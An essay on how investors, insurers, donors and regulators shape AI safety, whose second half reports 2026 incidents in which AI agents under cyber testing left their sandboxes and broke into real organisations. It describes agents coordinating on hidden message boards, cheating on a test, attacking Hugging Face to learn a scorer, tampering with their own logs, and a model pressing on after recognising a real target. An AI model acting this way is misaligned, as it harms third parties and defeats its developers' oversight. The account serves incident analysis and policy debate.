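The main attempt to make venture investors responsible for AI safety came from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit co-founded by Hemant Taneja, head of the venture firm General Catalyst. In November 2023, with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo present, the nonprofit announced a voluntary pledge covering the startups that investors fund. GovTech's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing* reports that the nonprofit counted 35 signatories, including General Catalyst, Mayfield, Bain Capital, Felicis, IVP and Lux Capital.

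The pledge had five parts:

- getting a company's leaders to commit to responsible AI
- being open about how the company uses AI
- forecasting its risks and benefits
- auditing and testing products for safety
- making regular improvements

The organizers chose startups because the White House commitments of that year covered large developers. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use*, quotes an adviser to the nonprofit who pointed out that young companies lack the teams big companies have for this work. An early plan, Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, described the accompanying guide as an "accountability mechanism" for startups and investors. But the pledge set no penalty for a fund that signed it and then backed a company with no safety tests. A Commerce Department official made a more modest claim in Axios' *VC firms working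 with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), calling such commitments first steps that could be "a bridge to regulation".

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, responded to the pledge with "Absolutely not." The Information later described "a loud chorus of jeers" from other venture investors at Taneja's wider philosophy that profit should come with purpose. Founders who dislike a fund's conditions can therefore raise money from investors who ridicule such conditions.

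There is little sign that the pledge has produced results. A page from the Startups & Society Initiative describes the nonprofit as coaching founders and planning a summit for September 2025, which may well help the founders who attend. But nobody seems to have published how many startups tested a product because of the pledge, or whether a signatory ever turned down a deal over it. By contrast, the sixteen developers that signed the White House commitments published enough for outsiders to score them.

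### What surveys of investors found

For a 2021 review, Amnesty International examined whether the 50 largest venture firms and three startup accelerators checked their investments for links to human rights abuses, such as selling surveillance equipment to a repressive government. It used public information and letters to the firms. Only one, the European firm Atomico, had a process that might meet the United Nations' standards. Eight of the ten largest firms showed no evidence of checking at all, according to Amnesty International UK's *World's top ten venture capital firms all failing over human rights*.

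A second survey, Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023), covered ten large funds and two accelerators that invested in generative AI. Published a month after the pledge, it reports that three of the twelve mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology and one stated that it checked for human rights problems before investing. Only two of the twelve, General Catalyst and Insight Partners, were among the pledge's named signatories.

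Amnesty campaigns on the issue, and its method can't distinguish a fund that does nothing from one that acts privately and ignores letters. Human rights checks also don't test for dangerous AI capabilities. But asking who will buy a surveillance product is easier than judging whether a model could help make a weapon, so funds that don't ask about buyers are unlikely to be good at judging models.

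A newer survey suggests that attitudes have moved further than practice. The investor group Reframe Venture and its partners surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73% thought companies with more responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Yet only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good (ImpactAlpha, *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*), and fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing (UK Private Capital, 2026).

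The organizers promote responsible investment, so the investors who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most. That makes the 73% less impressive and the 14% more striking. The word "responsible" is also broad. Storing customers' data securely helps a startup win contracts with hospitals, so a fund has a good reason to care about data security, but that reason doesn't extend to preventing a stranger from building a bioweapon.

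Pressure may have to come from the pension funds and endowments whose money the venture firms invest. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of these backers in an earlier study saw the harmful side effects of data and AI as a significant long-term risk to their investments. About half of the venture investors in the newer survey expected the subject to come up when they next raised money.

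Five firms raised 73.1% of all new American venture money in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). A pension fund that wants to invest with one of those firms isn't in a strong position to make demands. But if several large backers made a demand together, they would need to persuade only a few firms to affect most of the money.

### Theranos and FTX

Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that its machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The machine could run only about a dozen, and the company did most of its tests on other manufacturers' equipment.

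Much of Theranos's money came from rich families, not from funds that specialized in health care. Google's venture arm considered investing but did not. It had sent an employee to take a Theranos test at a pharmacy, where the staff wanted to draw blood from a vein, even though the company's technology was supposed to make that unnecessary.

That check cost almost nothing and protected the fund, but not patients, because the fund had no duty to tell anyone. Broughman and Wansley note that venture investors almost never criticize founders publicly, even those they turn down. Patients had to wait for *The Wall Street Journal* to expose the company in October 2015, and the following year Theranos voided or corrected tens of thousands of test results. Existing shareholders couldn't have removed Holmes, because her special shares carried more than 99% of the votes. In 2022, a jury convicted her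 of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had more experienced backers, including Sequoia, Paradigm and Temasek, a Singaporean state investment company. Its investors put in about $1.8 billion in total, but none had a seat on its board. Matt Huang, a co-founder of Paradigm, later testified that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had resisted having investors as directors when Huang raised the subject, but Paradigm still invested $278 million.

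In November 2022, FTX customers tried to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use it. Customers eventually recovered the dollar value their accounts had on the day of the bankruptcy, while FTX's investors lost most of their money.

Temasek spent about eight months checking FTX and saw audited accounts that showed a profit. A determined fraud can deceive careful people, so the case doesn't prove that the investors were lazy. But Paradigm knew that FTX had no proper board and accepted this, presumably because other funds were eager to invest without one. We shouldn't expect funds that waive a basic protection for their own money to insist on one that protects other people.

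A fund can pay an expert to attack an AI model before investing. The founder can't easily fake the result, so funds that order this test can detect safety problems more easily than fraud.

### The return of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power in November 2023 but still got what they wanted. They owned stakes in a subsidiary of a nonprofit. The nonprofit's board had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity and could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. On 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of this shortly before the public did.

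Several investors were at the center of the push to rehire Altman at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). Vinod Khosla, one of them, posted that his firm wanted Altman back but would support whatever he did next. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Microsoft got an observer seat, which it later gave up.

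The case shows that the board's legal right to dismiss an executive gave it little power once the staff and the main supplier of money and computing power were on the other side. It's impossible to separate the investors' influence from the employees', and it isn't clear that investors overruled a decision about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the old one hadn't acted because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

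OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave investors ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on their profits, which was initially 100 times the investment for the first investors. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. A safety committee can stop the release of a model. Under commitments to Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety questions.

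Investors still can't dismiss the board, and the rules for safety decisions are clearer than they were in 2023. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, and investors without a profit cap have more to lose from a delay. If the board tried to stop an important model, it could face the same pressure as before.

### Conditions, votes and disclosures

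Investors helped bring about that restructuring by making their money depend on it. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to provide up to $40 billion, including money from other investors, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. A safety-minded investor could use the same kind of condition, but the purpose of this one was to give shareholders a better claim on the profits.

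Public examples of safety conditions are much weaker. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* is a voluntary set of principles under which investors should consider, before and after investing, how a technology could affect free societies and whether criminals or hostile states could exploit it. In December 2025, Reframe Venture and its partners published AI questions for funds to ask startups. No frontier laboratory's investors seem to have announced that their money depends on a safety test, though a private contract might include such a condition.

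Shareholders of public companies can propose resolutions. In 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a union federation's request for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical rules it followed. The proposal failed, but managers often respond to a minority of that size. At Meta, a similar proposal has almost no chance of passing without the founder's support.

Anthropic's planned stock market listing would give new shareholders little influence, because its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with power over the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take charge once enough founders leave, and thinks it looks well suited to corporate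 governance but not to AI safety.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's October 2026 filing has 69,800 words on the risks to buyers of its shares, over four times as many as Meta's did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that these risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic's IPO filing lists human extinction as a risk to shareholders, but the length of the warning is a poor guide to how cautious the company is. Lawyers write these sections partly to protect a company from lawsuits, since a shareholder who read about a danger can't easily claim later that the company hid it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second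 document for the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal company.

The filing may still be useful. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so a laboratory has to describe its safety tests more carefully in a filing than in a blog post. Even without an AI law, securities regulators can punish a false description of a safety test, though they can't order the company to run a better test.

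### Insurers

So far, insurers have mainly tried to avoid covering AI. Since January 2026, the organization that writes standard American policy forms has offered insurers clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley sought regulators' permission to offer exclusions of their own, though AIG said it had no immediate plan to use them.

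When an insurer excludes a risk from a startup's policy, the startup's victims lose a possible source of compensation, and the startup has no insurer checking its precautions in exchange for a lower premium. The exclusion is mostly evidence that insurers can't price the risk.

A few specialists do the opposite. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded in 2025, wrote a safety standard for AI agents, has companies tested against it and arranges insurance for those that pass. A bank that refuses to buy an uninsured agent could make a small developer run tests that the developer's investors never asked for. But the underwriter earns more when more companies pass, so its standards will stay strict only if whoever pays the claims insists. Such policies also suit errors by AI customer-service agents much better than catastrophes, which would cost more than any private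 policy could cover.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Some investors have put far more effort into shaping AI law than the conduct of the companies they fund. In 2024, a16z's Martin Casado was a leading voice among the venture capitalists who opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). The governor vetoed the bill.

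For the 2026 congressional elections, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns). The network opposes strict AI rules, especially laws that vary by state. A rival network, Public First, supports safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one race in New York, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Bores lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke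 disclosure rules.

In the November election, the networks' biggest bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that groups favoring faster development struggled to win races despite their spending.

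*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that money probably came from the cryptocurrency groups, because The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

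Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans might have lost regardless of their views on AI. The win rate is also a poor measure of influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that the groups went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. A donation to a certain winner can't change the result, but it may make the winner more willing to listen to the donor afterwards. Other politicians may also have noticed what happened to Bores. The votes on next year's AI bills will be a better test of how much influence the investors gained from their spending.

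### Investors who want caution

A few funders have tried to use their money to make AI development safer. In 2017, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Although the money was a grant, it came with a board vote, which most investors in frontier laboratories have not had. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion, and $30 million would no longer have given a funder much influence.

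Even a large minority stake may carry no votes. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights or board seat. Google could probably have put more pressure on Anthropic by threatening to stop selling it computing power than by voting a 14% stake, but that threat would have put Google's own sales at risk.

Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic early, when investors should have had the most bargaining power. He now wants developers to stop using AI to build more AI, but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the core of its business plan. Tallinn's investment may have helped create a laboratory more careful than its rivals, but it hasn't given him the power to stop Anthropic from doing what he fears most.

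Anthropic doesn't urgently need anyone's money either. By Mowshowitz's account, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it could easily refuse an investor who asked for a safety condition. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and an investor would have a better chance of getting such a condition when those bills come due.

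## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing broke into other organizations' computers, although nobody had told them to attack those organizations. One victim caught an intrusion within days. Other intrusions went unnoticed for months, and probably no law required the companies to report them.

Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that normally has no internet connection. They usually turn off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work, to measure the most the model can do. The model runs as an agent, taking a long series of actions without anyone approving each one. A security flaw in the sandbox is especially dangerous in these tests because the model has instructions to break into something.

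### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. The main events of its case were:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a shared storage system as a message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the message board. On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
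- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the storage system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.
- From 9 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They stopped after its security team cut off their access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.
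- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's own systems started an internal investigation. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

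OpenAI took eleven days from the start of the intrusion to discover that its own models were responsible. During that time, the agents also broke into part of OpenAI's internal network.

OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. The two nonprofits found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already obtained the test's answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found an answer, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

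OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A test with fewer impossible tasks, or one that let an agent give up, might have caused much less trouble.

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash didn't understand what the message board meant. Before both Three Mile Island and the TWA crash, one company had failed to warn another, while at OpenAI the warning didn't pass between teams in the same company. Developers may know their systems better than outsiders do, but that knowledge is little help if the people who have it aren't the ones who can stop the test.

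### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems, affecting three organizations in total. Anthropic contacted the organizations on 27 July. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

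Irregular, a San Francisco security company, supplied the environment for the tests. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models therefore treated real computers as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data.

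That model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that the company was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped on its own when it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. Its first search had missed the case because that search left out a batch of records (SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*). The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

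Anthropic had been paying attention to related problems. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in this work it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had checked only a sample of the records for most evaluations, and only afterwards.

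Government testers can have accidents too. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Tests would still need a secure sandbox if they moved from companies to a government laboratory, as they would under some of the bills in Congress.

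### Meta's case

Meta's case became public through the press on 5 August, when Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Mann relied on unnamed sources, but Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

Irregular had also run this test. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the cause was the test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular had notified Meta of the incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta hasn't named the victim or said whether the model exposed any data. The public doesn't know when the intrusion happened or how long it took anyone to notice.

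### Who noticed, who acted and who paid

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | Irregular notified Meta; who noticed first isn't public |
| How long did it take? | Hugging Face stopped it in under five days; OpenAI made the link after eleven | About three months for an April case, over six for the January one | Not public |
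| Whom did the developer tell? | Hugging Face, the public and EU regulators | Irregular, the victims and the public | The press, after a leak |
| Did a law require a report? | Arguably in the EU; not in California, according to a state official | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who could order a change? | OpenAI's managers and board | Anthropic; Irregular, for its own environment | Meta; Irregular, for its own environment |
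| Who bore the cost? | Hugging Face and OpenAI | The victims and Anthropic | An unnamed company, and presumably Meta |
| Did an investor play a visible part? | No | No | No |

The developers made changes that slowed their work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and delayed its Astra model. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also asked outside testers to check that every task could be solved and to watch the tests in real time. No government ordered any of this. The US government had some power to intervene, since it had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, but it can't respond to an intrusion it hasn't heard about.

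A headline in Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put OpenAI's costs in the millions. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It also found that commercial AI models refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It used a Chinese model instead, which it could run on its own computers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) offered Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defense but mentioned no payment. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted $100 million in computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

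The developers don't mention their investors in their accounts of the incidents. A committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review, and investors may have privately pressured any of the companies. But an investor could hardly have noticed an intrusion that the developer had missed. Investors could have been more useful earlier, by making their funding conditional on live monitoring of dangerous tests.

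### American reporting duties

Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) explains why this requirement probably didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The laws in New York and Illinois define such incidents the same way.

Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might meet some of these conditions, but it probably doesn't meet all of them.

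Mission Local reports that on 10 August an official from the governor's emergency office told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". On 26 August, METR and Redwood revealed that agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer. This makes it more plausible that the agents deceived OpenAI, but not necessarily that the risk of catastrophe had increased. The definition of a reportable incident is flawed because the state would need the information in a report to know whether the developer had to send one.

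Even a report would have given California little information, because it only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description.

Governor Newsom's administration is considering changes to the law under an executive order. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that developers report a model's escape from its controls, or an attack it carries out by itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants the duty to cover all of a large developer's models, because it isn't publicly known whether the model mainly responsible for the attack crossed the law's training threshold. These changes are sensible, since it is much easier to establish that a model left its sandbox than that it increased the risk of catastrophe. The institute would also require developers to have reasonable ways of detecting incidents, because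 otherwise a company could avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

No federal AI law required a report. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, senators called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Members of the House asked Anthropic for details and complained, in a second letter from the Office of Representative Casar, that it had refused to provide some of them. A company can decline to answer a letter more easily than it can ignore a subpoena like the one Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI in August.

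### The EU's duty and the Commission's inquiries

OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier developers. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the Act's text clearly required this report.

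The Act's definition of a serious incident covers:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only harm to property might fit, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The drafters wrote the definition for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

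The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed. Neither document is binding, but the institute thinks their broader reading is right because the duty is meant to tell regulators about new dangers.

The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. The model that did most of the damage was for OpenAI's internal use only, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved. Its involvement probably brought the incident under the Act. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for saying nothing.

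Even so, the reporting has been incomplete. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Risky Business' *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* describes what was probably the same attack, which led the registry to stop accepting new users. OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, according to the institute. The company also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

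The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

The companies may have a defense. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". That exception may not apply to agents breaking into a company's servers, because the Act defines such testing as a trial that gathers data on how an AI system works in its intended use, and nobody intended these agents to leave the sandbox.

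The exemption is a weaker defense for models already on sale. The Act requires this kind of testing, so it would be odd if it did not cover the damage the tests caused. The Commission gained its power to impose fines only on 2 August, after the intrusions, so an investigation may concentrate on how the companies have tested their models since then.

### Candor and its limits

Of the six intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models in the table, the developers found four themselves and publicly announced their part in five. This is evidence of knowledge and candor, but mostly Anthropic's, since it made all four discoveries and four of the five announcements. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, because the victims it first contacted had noticed nothing. OpenAI made the fifth announcement after Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told law enforcement.

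Other evidence suggests that the public record is incomplete. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents using a German wiki as another message board. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. The timing is circumstantial evidence, but it's hard to explain otherwise. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew about the episode and apparently didn't disclose it.

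OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review. Three reviewers spent a total of six days at its offices, and the period they studied ended on 13 July, before the worst of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that apart from the removals they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic is much broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

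A few cases are enough to disprove the claim that developers' sandboxes are reliably sealed. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they showed the risk was no longer hypothetical but didn't establish an industry pattern. Meta's case adds less evidence than it seems to, because it had the same cause as Anthropic's first three. An error at one testing company can affect several developers at once, and a regulator that watched only the developers might miss it.

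The cases can't show how common such intrusions are or which developer is safest. A developer that found and announced all ten of its intrusions would look twice as bad as one that had twenty, found ten and announced five. A developer that has announced none may be careful or secretive, or may not have looked.

Spot checks by outsiders would probably miss rare intrusions. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved an intrusion, so an inspector who examined 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any. For an even chance, the inspector would have needed to examine about 15,000. A useful inspection would have to search all the records automatically, and the law would have to require developers to keep them.
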